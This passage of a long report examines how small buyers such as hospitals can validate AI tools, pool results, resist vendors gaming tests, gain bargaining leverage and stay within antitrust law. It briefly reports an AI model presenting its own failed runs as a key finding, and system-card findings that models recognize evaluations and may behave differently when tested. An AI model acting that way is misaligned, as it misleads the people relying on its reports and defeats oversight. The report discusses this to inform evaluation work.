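General-purpose models raise the same problem in a different form, because customers use them for very different work. The research group Epoch AI combines many standard tests, or *benchmarks*, into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie. Epoch also graded both models' work by hand on tasks from its own daily work. On these tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026).

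*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the previous round, gives an idea of what the index misses. When asked to run a small experiment, the earlier GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22 percent of its runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 65 percent in that round. Unless Epoch changed the tasks a good deal, one update from each company turned that tie into a 17-point gap within a month.

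Another organization's tasks would produce a different ranking. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. They deliberately left out government to focus on the fields where the most advanced models matter most. Epoch's result is a local validation for a group of AI researchers. A town clerk choosing a model to answer residents' questions about permits could not rely on either ranking.

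### What a pooled result tells one hospital

How much a member can learn from other members' results depends on how much the members differ, and this can be calculated. Suppose a hospital sees 40 true cases of sepsis a year and its tool catches 32 of them, or 80 percent. With so few cases, chance alone gives that rate a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the tool's long-run rate at this hospital could be anywhere from 68 to 92 percent.

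Now suppose that fifty such hospitals pool their results. Their true rates differ, with a standard deviation of 8 points, which means that about two-thirds of them lie within 8 points of the average. Write *p* for the share of cases caught (0.8), *n* for the cases at each hospital (40), *k* for the number of hospitals (50) and *τ* for the standard deviation between hospitals (0.08). Two quantities are enough for the rest:

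- The variance due to luck at one hospital is *v* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* = 0.8 × 0.2/40 = 0.004.
- The variance in predicting a new hospital from the pool is *P* = *τ*² + (*τ*² + *v*)/*k* = 0.0064 + 0.0002 = 0.0066.

| Estimate | 95 percent margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital's rate, from its own 40 cases | 1.96 × √*v* | 12 points |
| The average rate, from fifty hospitals | 1.96 × √((*τ*² + *v*)/*k*) | 3 points |
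| A new hospital's rate, from the pool alone | 1.96 × √*P* | 16 points |
| A new hospital's rate, from the pool and its own 40 cases | 1.96 × √(1/(1/*v* + 1/*P*)) | 10 points |

The pool fixes the average to within about 3 points. But a new hospital with no data of its own could be as much as 16 points above or below that average, so the pooled result is less informative for it than a year of its own cases would be. Combining the pooled result with the hospital's own narrows the margin to 10 points. The hospital's own result has a weight of *P*/(*P* + *v*), or 62 percent, and the pooled result has the rest. If the tool caught only 28 of the hospital's 40 cases, or 70 percent, the best estimate would be about 74 percent.

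Put differently, the pooled result is worth about 24 extra cases to this hospital, or seven months of waiting. That is useful but hardly a substitute for local validation. A hospital with only 10 cases a year would gain more, because its own margin is about 25 points and the pool would cut it to about 13. (The formulas are approximate, especially with so few cases.)

Expanding the pool from 50 hospitals to 500 would shrink the margin for a new hospital only from 15.9 points to 15.7, because nearly all of it comes from real differences between hospitals. If the standard deviation between hospitals were only 3 points, the pool alone would predict a new hospital's rate to within about 6 points, and the hospital could do less local validation. If it were 15 points, the pool alone would leave a margin of 30, and adding it to the hospital's own data would improve the estimate by only one point.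 A standard deviation near 15 may be more realistic for some products. Among Medi-Span hospitals that shared the most common records system, Leapfrog scores had a standard deviation of 14.5 points, although some of that variation is due to chance on a short test.

A shared body can tell which case it is in only if it keeps results separate by site. In the example, the fifty observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 10.2 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 6.3 points, and subtracting the variances gives a true spread of √(10.2² − 6.3²), or about 8 points. If the body reported only "80 percent across fifty hospitals", members could not see how much sites differ, and each would be left to assume that 80 percent was its own rate.

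Results by site also let the body investigate why performance varies. If the sepsis model does worse where more infections begin on the wards, a hospital can compare itself with others that have a similar mix. If twenty similar hospitals varied by only 5 points, a new member with no data could expect to be within about 10 points of their average instead of 16. These calculations assume that the new hospital resembles those in the pool, so they may not hold for Artesia if the pool consists of university hospitals.

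Pooling is much better at detecting changes that affect every hospital. Fifty hospitals with 40 cases each a year together see about 167 cases a month, enough to measure their combined rate to within about 6 percentage points. If an update cut the tool's rate from 80 to 70 percent everywhere, the body would probably notice within about a month. A single hospital, with three or four cases a month, could take years to notice.

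### Sharing the method and keeping the results local

A shared body can lower the cost of local validation by designing the test once and letting each member run it. To test a model that predicts sepsis, a hospital first applies it to past records, or runs it on current patients without showing clinicians the scores. The hospital determines which patients count as true cases before anyone looks at the model's predictions. It then counts the cases caught and the false alarms at several thresholds, and picks a threshold its staff can cope with. The shared body can supply the case definition and the counting program, which require most of the expertise.

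The four health systems in the Epic study worked much like this. They used the same definition of sepsis and the same method, but each analyzed its own patients and shared only the results, not patient data. When a product already runs inside each hospital, this approach is simpler than building a secure testing environment.

Leapfrog's test applies the same idea nationally, and almost 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024. The test is free, though it takes staff time, and the results are public, according to *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance*. A body for AI buyers could copy it for note-taking tools by sending every member the same recordings of scripted consultations to play to its own installation. This would reveal bad settings and outdated versions, but each hospital would still need a sample of real visits to see how well the tool works with its own patients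 and rooms.

In November 2024 the American College of Radiology (2024), a professional society for radiologists, launched Assess-AI, a shared registry that monitors AI programs for reading medical images after departments have bought them. One such program might flag a possible brain bleed on a scan. Departments need to keep monitoring these programs because they change their scanners and protocols over time, as a speaker quoted in Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms* pointed out. Patient populations also change, as Fornell notes in *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*.

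For each site, the registry calculates how often the program's results agree with the radiologists' reports. The site sees its own rate beside a national benchmark and the rates of similar facilities, according to the American College of Radiology. The registry also records the scanner, the protocol and the software version. These records help identify the likely cause of a drop in agreement, such as a new scanner if the drop is at one hospital, or a software update if it is at every site. Members get results by site and a comparison with their peers, which is close to the arrangement that the pooling calculation supports.

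Agreement is easy to measure but doesn't guarantee accuracy. If a program and a radiologist disagree on 30 scans out of 1,000, a second radiologist can review those 30 in an afternoon. But a bleed that both missed counts as agreement, and so does a case where the radiologist saw the program's answer first and went along with it. The registry would therefore benefit from an occasional review of scans on which everyone agreed.

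In 2026 the College approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which guides departments on installing, monitoring and governing these tools, and published the registry's technical design, according to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026). These descriptions come from the organization that runs the service, so they show that shared monitoring is practical, but not how many failing programs it has caught.

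### Products built to pass, and models that recognize a test

Even a test that represents every member's patients can mislead if the vendor knows what is in it. Under a 2009 law, the American government paid doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records if the software had passed certification tests. The software had to be able to retrieve standard drug codes from a complete database. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, eClinicalWorks instead typed the 16 codes from the test directly into its program. The government also alleged that the certified software did not always check for drug interactions or reliably record orders for scans.

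The independent certifier had passed eClinicalWorks's product. The lawsuit against the company began with Brendan Delaney, a whistleblower and software technician who had worked for New York City's government. The company and several of its employees settled in 2017 for $155 million, without any finding of liability. Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations* reported that the chief executive, Girish Navani, said the settlement recognized that the company had addressed the issues.

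Under the settlement, eClinicalWorks had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, keep a full list of those problems on its customer portal, and pay an outside organization to review its quality controls for five years. These duties apply to software already in use, where customers encounter drugs that the test left out.

A vendor of AI products could game a test in less obvious ways, such as tuning its product on the published questions or giving a better model to an account it knows belongs to an evaluator. It can also benefit unintentionally if the questions end up in the model maker's training data. Hong and colleagues compare a model trained toward a benchmark to a student whose teachers teach to the SAT.

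More recently, the models' own behavior has become part of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the long safety report published with the model, has a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how a test works or what the tester wants to see. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, according to the system card that Mowshowitz reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026).

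A model's ability to recognize a test probably matters little for many of the things a small hospital wants to know. Recognizing that a consultation is scripted does not make a model's speech recognition more accurate. It matters more for tests of conduct, such as whether a benefits chatbot admits that it doesn't know an answer, follows a rule that slows it down, or keeps one resident's details from another. A model can do all of these things during a test and still behave differently in ordinary use. A shared body should therefore trust a good score on conduct less than a good score on accuracy, especially when the test looks artificial.

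### Hidden items, rotation and monitoring in use

The simplest defense is to keep the test questions secret. One drug code from outside the list of 16 would probably have exposed eClinicalWorks. Subtler faults take more questions to detect. If a product fails on 5 percent of inputs, an evaluator needs to test 59 random inputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

Good secret questions are hard to collect. OpenAI built one of its biology tests for GPT-6.2 Astra from 21 unpublished experimental results, which it had to get from seven academics, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). A test with so few questions is also imprecise. If they were yes-or-no questions, a score of 70 percent would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

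A secret test also becomes less secret with use. When a hospital plays a scripted consultation to a tool that runs in the vendor's cloud, the vendor receives the recording and may keep it. A contract can forbid the vendor to train on the recording, but the hospital would struggle to find out whether the vendor had done so. A vendor that scores badly will also reasonably ask to see the questions, in case some are wrong.

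Rotating the test questions deals with much of this. Leapfrog draws a slightly different test for each hospital from a larger bank of questions, and aims to make every version equally hard. A shared body could do the same and publish the questions it retires, so that vendors can check them and outsiders can judge whether the test was fair. It would then have to keep writing replacements. If a clinician needs two hours to write and check one scripted consultation, a set of 100 takes 200 hours, and replacing a quarter of the set takes 50 more hours each year, or one hour per hospital if fifty hospitals share the work. Someone also has to confirm that the new scripts are as hard as the old ones. Otherwise, a change in a product's score may reflect only a change in the test.

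Members can make tests harder to recognize by running them through their ordinary accounts, at ordinary times, with realistic patient names and details. This costs little, but members need to be careful to keep the fictitious patients out of bills and real medical records.

A test is hardest to game when its answers do not exist yet. A vendor cannot have trained its model on next month's patients, and a real patient's case gives a model no sign that it is being tested. This is a good argument for monitoring products in use, which CHAI turned to after dropping its plan to test them before purchase. But monitoring finds faults only after a product has reached patients, so some testing beforehand is still needed.

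Monitoring can also mislead, because a tool in use can influence the records used to judge it. The Epic study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, although the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version went live. A hospital can check by having clinicians review a sample of charts without seeing the scores, but this takes time from some of its most expensive staff.

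For note-taking tools, if fifty hospitals shared the 600-draft check and repeated it every three months, each would review 12 drafts a quarter, which would take about eight hours a year. A hospital would learn almost nothing about its own error rate from 12 drafts, but with all 600, the hospitals would have a fair chance of noticing that a new version had begun to make serious errors everywhere. A hospital with unusual patients or settings would still have to check more of its own drafts.

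## What leverage is and how joining together can create it

Fifty hospitals that find a serious fault in their note-taking tool can warn their doctors or stop using it, but getting the vendor to repair it is harder. Some vendors will fix a fault as soon as a customer reports it, especially if the repair is cheap. If the repair is expensive or the vendor disputes the finding, the hospitals need *leverage*, the ability to make a vendor do something it would not otherwise do. The third premise, that a shared body's findings change what vendors do, holds only if joining together gives small buyers leverage they lacked separately.

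### Four sources of leverage

The most familiar source of leverage is a credible threat to leave. A hospital that can switch to another product, or go back to typing its own notes, can refuse bad terms. But the threat is credible only if the hospital would be better off leaving than staying, and an experienced vendor can often judge this as well as the hospital can.

Better information also helps. If a hospital knows that the vendor let a neighboring hospital run its own tests, the vendor can't claim that it never allows this. A shared body can collect this kind of knowledge with little effort, because each member already knows what terms it obtained.

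When members commit to buying together, their many small purchases become one that the vendor can win or lose. GAO's *Group Purchasing Organizations* (2002), testimony from the US Congress's audit office, gives an example involving stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. A hospital that bought only a quarter of its stents from one manufacturer might pay nearly three times as much per stent as one that bought all of them there.

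Law can make a vendor answerable to someone other than its customers. A settlement with the American government required eClinicalWorks to tell customers promptly about safety problems. Dutch schools and ministries relied on European privacy law in their talks with Microsoft over Copilot. Legal duties are especially valuable to small buyers because they bind a vendor however little the customer spends.

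A group can have leverage over price but none over testing or the product's behavior. A discount costs the vendor only the money it takes off that group's bill. Allowing tests does the vendor almost no harm if the product does well, but a bad result could drive away customers outside the group, so a vendor might readily give a group 10 percent off and still never let it test. Changing the product takes engineers' time, though the improved version can then serve every customer.

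A group can influence how a product behaves only if its members are willing to refuse it, so the promises that win discounts can weaken that influence. The hospital with the cheap stents, for example, had promised to buy. A group that promises a vendor all its business for five years may get an excellent price, but it can't threaten to leave if the product gets worse in the second year.

### How alternatives and information divide the gains

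Suppose a tool is worth $30,000 a year to a hospital and costs the vendor $6,000 a year to supply. The deal creates a gain of $24,000 a year, and the price determines how the two sides divide it. If neither side has an alternative and they split the gain equally, the price is $18,000 and each side gains $12,000.

Now a rival appears whose tool would leave the hospital $16,000 better off. Choosing the first vendor over the rival creates an extra gain of only $8,000. If the hospital and the first vendor split that equally, the hospital ends up $20,000 better off. The option of switching to the rival has lowered the first vendor's price by $8,000, to $10,000, even though the hospital stays with that vendor.

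Few negotiations end in an equal split, partly because one side can usually wait longer than the other. Grennan and Swanson (2019), in *Transparency and Negotiated Prices*, start from a standard model in which buyer and seller take turns making offers. Write *c* for the vendor's cost, *V* for the gain from the deal, and *b* and *s* for the share of its value that the buyer and seller each keep when agreement slips by one round. If the buyer makes the first offer and both sides know all these numbers, the price is

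*p* = *c* + *V* × *s*(1 − *b*)/(1 − *bs*).

In the example without a rival, *c* is $6,000 and *V* is $24,000. If both sides keep 90 percent of the value each round, the price is about $17,400. If the vendor keeps only 80 percent, perhaps because its sales staff need to close deals before the quarter ends, the price drops to about $12,900.

The hospital usually doesn't know which kind of vendor it faces. If it assumes the worse kind, it will offer $17,400 to a vendor that would have taken $12,900, and the vendor has no reason to correct the mistake. Knowing what other buyers pay can prevent this. Grennan and Swanson studied hospitals that gained access to a database of each other's prices. Those that had been paying the most for products they bought in large quantities saved an average of 3.9 percent on items such as stents and artificial hips, and 1.6 percent on commodities. The savings were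 limited partly because hospitals often had to wait to renegotiate their contracts.

A body for AI buyers could keep a similar record of which vendors have agreed to audit rights, notice of new versions or tests on a customer's own data. The record would be most useful to a small hospital that would otherwise believe a salesperson who says "we never do that." It could not help with a vendor that has in fact refused every customer.

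### Why a larger order may not get better terms

*The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining* (Chipty and Snyder, 1999), a study of cable television, concluded that a merger of buyers could strengthen or weaken their bargaining position. The effect depends on how the *surplus*, the total gain from trade, grows as the supplier serves more customers. Merging helps the buyers if each additional customer adds less to the surplus than the one before (a concave curve), and hurts them if each adds more (a convex curve).

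Normann, Ruffle and Snyder tested this idea in *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?* with 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London. In each round, one seller faced two small buyers who wanted one unit each and a large buyer who wanted two. Every unit was worth 100 points to its buyer, and supplying all four cost the seller 80 points. The buyers made offers, and the seller accepted or rejected each one.

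In one version of the game, the seller's four units cost 0, 5, 15 and 60 points to make. Each buyer has to assume that the others will reach a deal, so a small buyer is in effect bargaining over the last unit and must offer 60. The large buyer is bargaining over the last two, which cost 75 together, or 37.5 each. In another version, every unit costs 20, so both large and small buyers should offer 20 per unit.

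The participants' offers were often not close to these figures, but they followed the same pattern. When costs rose, large buyers offered 12 percent less per unit than small ones, and 14 percent less among the offers that sellers accepted. When costs were constant or falling, size made almost no difference.

AI products probably resemble the versions with constant or falling costs. Once a note-taking tool works, adding a hospital takes some computing and support, and the sixtieth hospital probably costs no more to serve than the tenth. The vendor's costs therefore give it no reason to charge sixty hospitals less together than separately. Joining together could even hurt the hospitals if they were most of the vendor's customers. A single hospital can offer little more than the cost of serving it and leave other customers to pay for the product's development, but sixty hospitals buying as one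 can't do this if there are hardly any other customers.

Yet large buyers do get better terms in some industries with similar costs. An extra household adds little to the cost of a television program, but *Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry* (Doudchenko and Yurukoglu, 2016) estimates that large distributors such as Comcast paid about 25 percent less for content than smaller ones. Discounts can therefore have causes other than costs. A large buyer may be able to threaten to make the product itself, or a cautious seller may fear losing so much revenue at once. Normann and colleagues also cite two field studies that found discounts for large buyers where suppliers competed, but not where one supplier had a monopoly.

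Size can also make it harder for a buyer to switch sellers. Inderst and Montez's *Buyer Power and Mutual Dependency in a Model of Negotiations* describes size as a source of mutual dependency, since a large buyer and its seller would each struggle to replace the other. If sixty hospitals left a vendor in the same month, a small rival might not have enough staff to install its product in all of them. A group with 500 members and no alternative vendor may therefore have less leverage than one with 50 members and two good alternatives.

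### When a vendor will pay for a fix

The economics of software make a group discount doubtful, but they make joint pressure to change how the software behaves more promising, because the vendor has to pay for a fix only once. For example, a hypothetical tool might often omit the new dose when a doctor changes a patient's medicine. Fixing it would cost the vendor $1.5 million, and the improved version could then serve every customer.

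Each of 60 hospitals pays the vendor $150,000 over a three-year contract. Of this, $90,000 is margin, the amount left after the costs of serving that hospital. If one hospital threatens to leave on its own, the vendor would rather lose that $90,000 than spend $1.5 million fixing the fault. Together, the 60 hospitals are worth $5.4 million in margin. The fix pays for itself if it keeps at least 17 hospitals that would otherwise leave on the evaluation body's advice, or about 28 percent of the group.

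| What changes in the example | Hospitals that must be ready to leave | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 28% |
| The fix costs $300,000 | 4 | 7% |
| The fix costs $6 million | 67, more than the group has | – |
| The group has won a $30,000 discount for each hospital | 25 | 42% |
| Each hospital is worth only $20,000 in margin | 75, more than the group has | – |
| The group has 200 hospitals | 17 | 9% |
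| The fix also earns the vendor $540,000 from other customers | 11 | 18% |

The vendor will act only if it fears losing 17 hospitals, whether the group has 60 members or 200. Recruiting more members helps because it makes it easier to find 17 that are serious about leaving. The kind of fault matters more than either number. Adding an instruction that stops the tool from guessing at doses might cost a few thousand dollars, so the risk of losing even one hospital might be enough. No group of this size could make the vendor rebuild its speech recognition.

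A discount makes it harder for buyers to get a product fixed, because the vendor then loses less when a customer leaves. Inderst and Wey, two economists who study bargaining, examine the concern that powerful buyers discourage their suppliers from investing and innovating. A group that cares about quality may do better to pay the ordinary price and ask for a better product.

The vendor may also try to buy off the hospitals most likely to leave. If 24 are ready to go, it stands to lose $2.16 million and should prefer paying for the fix to losing them. But it could instead offer each of the 24 a $25,000 discount, $600,000 in total, and leave the fault unfixed. The body can remove this incentive by insisting that every member receive the same concession, because a $25,000 discount for all 60 hospitals would cost $1.5 million, as much as the fix.

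The hospitals could also offer to pay for the work themselves, at $25,000 each. This makes sense if the fault costs each of them more than that in corrections and risk. But every hospital would prefer the others to pay, which is the same problem a shared body has in collecting dues.

For the company that made the underlying model, by contrast, the loss of these hospitals would not show up in the accounts. The 60 hospitals pay the vendor $9 million over three years. If the vendor spends a tenth of that on access to the model, the model maker receives $900,000. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported that November. At that rate, it takes in $900,000 about every seven minutes and the full $9 million in about 70 minutes.

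By contrast, a vendor with $30 million in annual sales gets a tenth of its sales from this group and would probably send its chief executive to meet the hospitals. It can fix many faults without the model maker's help, by changing its instructions to the model, adding a check on the output or moving to another company's model. A shared body should therefore usually direct its demands at the vendor and ask for changes the vendor can make. If the vendor is Microsoft, the hospitals' spending is again a negligible share of sales and gives them little leverage.

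### What can weaken the threat

High switching costs are the most common obstacle. If 20 clinicians each spend 10 hours learning a new tool, and their time costs $150 an hour, the hospital loses $30,000. Connecting the tool to its records system might cost another $20,000. A hospital that spends $15,000 a year correcting the old tool's mistakes would need more than three years to recover the cost of leaving. Its doctors could reasonably keep using the old tool while continuing to complain about it.

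The body can address this by choosing when to act. A hospital has more freedom when its contract is about to end, and the most before it has bought anything. Members could arrange for their contracts to end within the same few months, so that the vendor has to win them all again at once. The body could also publish its findings early enough to inform hospitals that are still choosing. In the example, failing to win 17 new customers hurts the vendor as much as losing 17 existing ones.

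Some hospitals have hardly any alternatives. Only two or three tools may work with their records system, and these may all use the same model, so changing vendors would not remove a fault that comes from the model. A hospital can always do without a tool, but at one like Artesia, Jewell would go back to finishing his notes at 7. If the alternatives are this bad, the body should ask for changes that are easy for the vendor to make, such as a warning on uncertain doses.

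Members may also ignore the advice. If the vendor thinks that each of the 60 hospitals has a 20 percent chance of leaving, it expects to lose 12 of them, or $1.08 million, and has no reason to pay for the fix. Losing 20 hospitals that are certain to leave would cost it $1.8 million. A small group that reliably follows the advice can therefore have more influence than a large group that might not. Members can't easily bluff for long, because a vendor that sees them renew their contracts after one warning will take the next less seriously.

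Commitment can also hurt members. Performance varies between sites, so a hospital might have to give up a tool that works well in its own tests because of problems elsewhere. A sensible commitment would let a member opt out if it has evidence from its own patients that the tool works well. This exception weakens the threat slightly, but without it careful hospitals might not join.

The hardest objection to test is that a large buyer would have won the change anyway. A hospital chain worth $2 million in margin could make the same $1.5 million fix worthwhile on its own. If it had already complained, the small hospitals' campaign would have added nothing, even if the vendor's announcement thanked them. If the chain were worth only $1.2 million, the fix would not be worthwhile for the chain alone, but adding four small hospitals would be enough to make it so. Small buyers add most when a fault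 barely affects large ones, such as a bad connection to a records system that only small hospitals use. To claim credit for a change, a shared body would need to show that the vendor had previously refused to make it, or that no large customer was asking for it.

### How competition law limits joint buying

The hospitals' agreement to act together may raise legal problems. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, including agreements among buyers. If all the buyers in a market jointly push prices below the competitive level, suppliers may respond by cutting output, quality or research. Hospitals that compete for patients might also use a buying group to conceal an agreement to fix the prices they charge.

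For many years American hospitals had clear guidance on this. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, described a "safety zone" for joint purchasing in health care in a policy statement that they first issued in 1993. They promised not to challenge a group, absent extraordinary circumstances, if it passed two tests:

- The group's purchases made up less than 35 percent of total sales of the product in the relevant market. This made it unlikely that the group could force prices too low.
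- The jointly bought products cost less than 20 percent of the total revenue of each member that competed with other members. This limited the risk that shared costs would lead to shared prices.

In one of the statement's examples, two competing hospitals in a small town wanted to buy supplies jointly with hospitals in a city 100 miles away. The agencies would not have objected, because the markets for bandages and gowns were regional or national and the group's share of them would be small. The agencies also listed safeguards for groups outside the safety zone: members should be free to buy elsewhere, an independent negotiator should do the bargaining, and the group should not share what one member tells it with the others. Members could still volunteer to buy a set amount in return for a discount. But buyers that only agreed on the price they would pay, without combining any purchasing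 work, automatically broke the law.

The group of 60 hospitals would have passed both tests easily. It spends $3 million a year on the tool, which would reach 35 percent of the market only if the market were smaller than about $8.6 million. A hospital with $40 million in revenue spends about 0.125 percent of that on the tool, though the 20 percent test would also count anything else it bought through the group.

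The safety zone ended when the Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023 and the FTC followed on July 14, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *FTC Joins DOJ in Withdrawal of Healthcare Antitrust Guidelines*. This also mattered outside health care, because buying groups in many industries had used the policy as a guide, as the law firm Winston & Strawn pointed out. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. They then asked for comments, due by April 24, 2026, on possible new guidance. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement seems to have appeared since.

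The loss of the guidance did not make joint purchasing illegal. A small group that combines real purchasing work and leaves its members free to buy elsewhere still looks safe, but it no longer has an official promise that the agencies won't challenge it. A 1984 federal law also shields local governments, including school districts, from antitrust damages, though not from court orders to stop.

The European Commission gives buyers firmer guidance. Its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, treat joint purchasing as unlikely to harm competition if the members' combined share is at most 15 percent in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. The Commission distinguishes joint purchasing from buyer cartels, in which companies secretly coordinate their conduct while each buys separately. It generally regards a buying alliance's threat to break off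 talks or temporarily stop ordering as part of bargaining, and judges the threat by its effects.

According to Legal 500's *Proceed With Caution* (2026), an article by lawyers at Mayer Brown, the EU is also more permissive than the United States toward joint environmental commitments. European public bodies may have even more freedom. In *FENIN* (2006), the EU's highest court held that organizations running Spain's public health system were not subject to competition law when they bought medical supplies for free public care.

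### Publishing findings and agreeing to refuse a vendor

A shared body takes a bigger legal risk if its members agree to refuse a vendor, which lawyers call a *group boycott*. Two US Supreme Court decisions are directly relevant to bodies that test products or buy jointly.

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the maker of a ceramic gas burner sued the American Gas Association, which tested burners and gave approved ones a seal. The association had twice declined to approve the maker's burner, and gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The maker alleged that the tests weren't objective and that its competitors, who belonged to the association, had influenced them. The court allowed the case to go ahead without deciding whether the tests were fair, because it was ruling only on whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

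The court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A buying cooperative of office-supply retailers had expelled a member, which called the expulsion a boycott. The court did not automatically condemn the expulsion, because such cooperatives often make buying more efficient. The expelled retailer first had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. Although the case concerned an expelled member rather than a rejected supplier, its reasoning should help a group of 60 hospitals with a tiny share of the market.

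A good motive is a weaker antitrust defense than a hospital might expect. In a debate about safety agreements between AI developers, published in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one expert said that a Supreme Court ruling on an engineers' association arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Hospitals that buy AI are in a different position from developers, but they would still do better to argue that independent testing helps vendors compete on quality than that safety risks justified a boycott.

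Recent cases about advertising come closer to what a shared body might do. In April 2026 the FTC accused three large advertising agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of conspiring to adopt common "brand safety" standards for which websites were unsuitable for advertisements. According to the law firm Proskauer, the complaint alleged that since 2018 the six biggest agencies had worked through two trade associations to agree on these standards instead of competing with different ones. Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu* reported that the three companies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing. Havas, the last of the six, later accepted an order forbidding it from making agreements to set common brand safety standards, according to the FTC.

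These agencies dominated their industry, and the FTC objected especially to what it saw as political discrimination. A few dozen hospitals with a standard for medication errors are a much less likely target. But the case shows that a shared standard for rejecting sellers can itself attract a lawsuit, even if the buyers call it a safety measure.

Elon Musk's company X brought a similar case in 2024 against the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies, alleging that they had organized a boycott through the federation's Global Alliance for Responsible Media. Two days later the alliance said it would halt its activities because it could not afford to fight the suit, as Webster (2024) reported in Fortune. A federal judge dismissed the case on March 26, 2026, about 19 months after that announcement, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers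 of illegal boycott* (2026). Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content* quotes the judge's reasoning that if the alliance stood between X and its customers, this was equivalent to the customers "themselves deciding not to deal".

*X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (Holt, 2026) reports that X and the federation settled in July, but X is appealing the dismissal of its case against the advertisers. The Justice Department supports X, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (Yun, 2026) argues that when members of an association bargain jointly for better terms, they directly harm the company they are bargaining with. If the appeals court agrees, a vendor that loses business to a buyers' group may find it easier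 to sue. The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, argues that X has shown the right kind of injury but takes no position on whether the alleged boycott harmed competition. The advertisers have asked the court to uphold the dismissal, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

Publishing test results is much safer, because each reader can decide what to do with them. X also sued two nonprofits that had collected its users' posts to study hate speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that one appeals judge, at a hearing in 2026, doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. Those remarks are not a ruling, and a vendor can still sue over false statements or a broken contract. A shared body should therefore keep its test records, let the vendor respond before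 publication, and check that its members' contracts permit it to share the results.

The legally safest arrangement is also the easiest for a vendor to ignore. If members are free to disregard a bad result, the vendor may bet that most of them will. A joint tender can avoid this problem. The body announces a minimum score on an objective test, invites every vendor to compete, and awards a contract to one or more products that pass. Members volunteer in advance to buy a certain amount under the contract but can still buy elsewhere, as the old safety zone policy allowed. A vendor that fails loses the sale, as it would in any other tender, and can fix its product and try again at the next one. The body should keep vendors and their competitors off the scoring panel. Before the first tender, it could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether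 it intends to challenge a plan.

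## What hospital purchasing groups achieved

American hospitals run joint tenders through group purchasing organizations (GPOs), mostly for products such as gloves, drugs and pacemakers. The first GPOs appeared in the early twentieth century, and about 98 percent of hospitals now use one. The largest, Vizient, pools more than $140 billion of demand in its contracts, according to a federal appeals court ruling, *Endure Industries v. Vizient* (5th Cir. 2026). If pooling gives small buyers influence over vendors, one would expect to see it in hospital purchasing.

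### How a GPO contract works

*GPOS and the Health Care Supply Chain* (Johnston and Rooney, 2012) describes how a GPO usually awards a contract. Rooney was president of the GPOs' trade association, so the account is friendly but well informed. A GPO announces when it will take offers for a type of product, such as syringes, and asks suppliers for information. A committee of clinicians from member hospitals reviews the answers and decides what the contract should require. The GPO then issues a request for proposals, discards bids that don't meet the requirements, and scores the rest. In one common method, price accounts for about half of the score, and the other half covers factors such as patient safety, the quality of the supplier's factories and the range of similar products it sells. After negotiations and final offers, the GPO awards a contract to one or more suppliers, often for three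 years.

Each hospital places its own orders at the GPO's contract price, and the vendor pays the GPO a fee on the sales. The price usually depends on the share of its purchases that the hospital commits to the vendor. A hospital that promises 85 percent might get a better price than one that promises 60 percent. Johnston and Rooney report that buyers often choose the lower commitment anyway, which suggests that they value being able to buy elsewhere.

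Some groups ask their members for more commitment. When GAO surveyed purchasing groups in 2002, one called Consorta wanted its members to make 85 to 90 percent of their purchases through its contracts, and another, HealthTrust, did not let members join a second group. Vizient now runs a rebate program with 13 bundles of products. A hospital that joins must estimate its spending for the coming year on each product in a bundle. It gets the rebate on a product only if it meets 90 percent of the estimate, and gets no rebates on the bundle unless it meets 75 percent overall. Vizient checks each quarter whether the hospital is meeting these thresholds.

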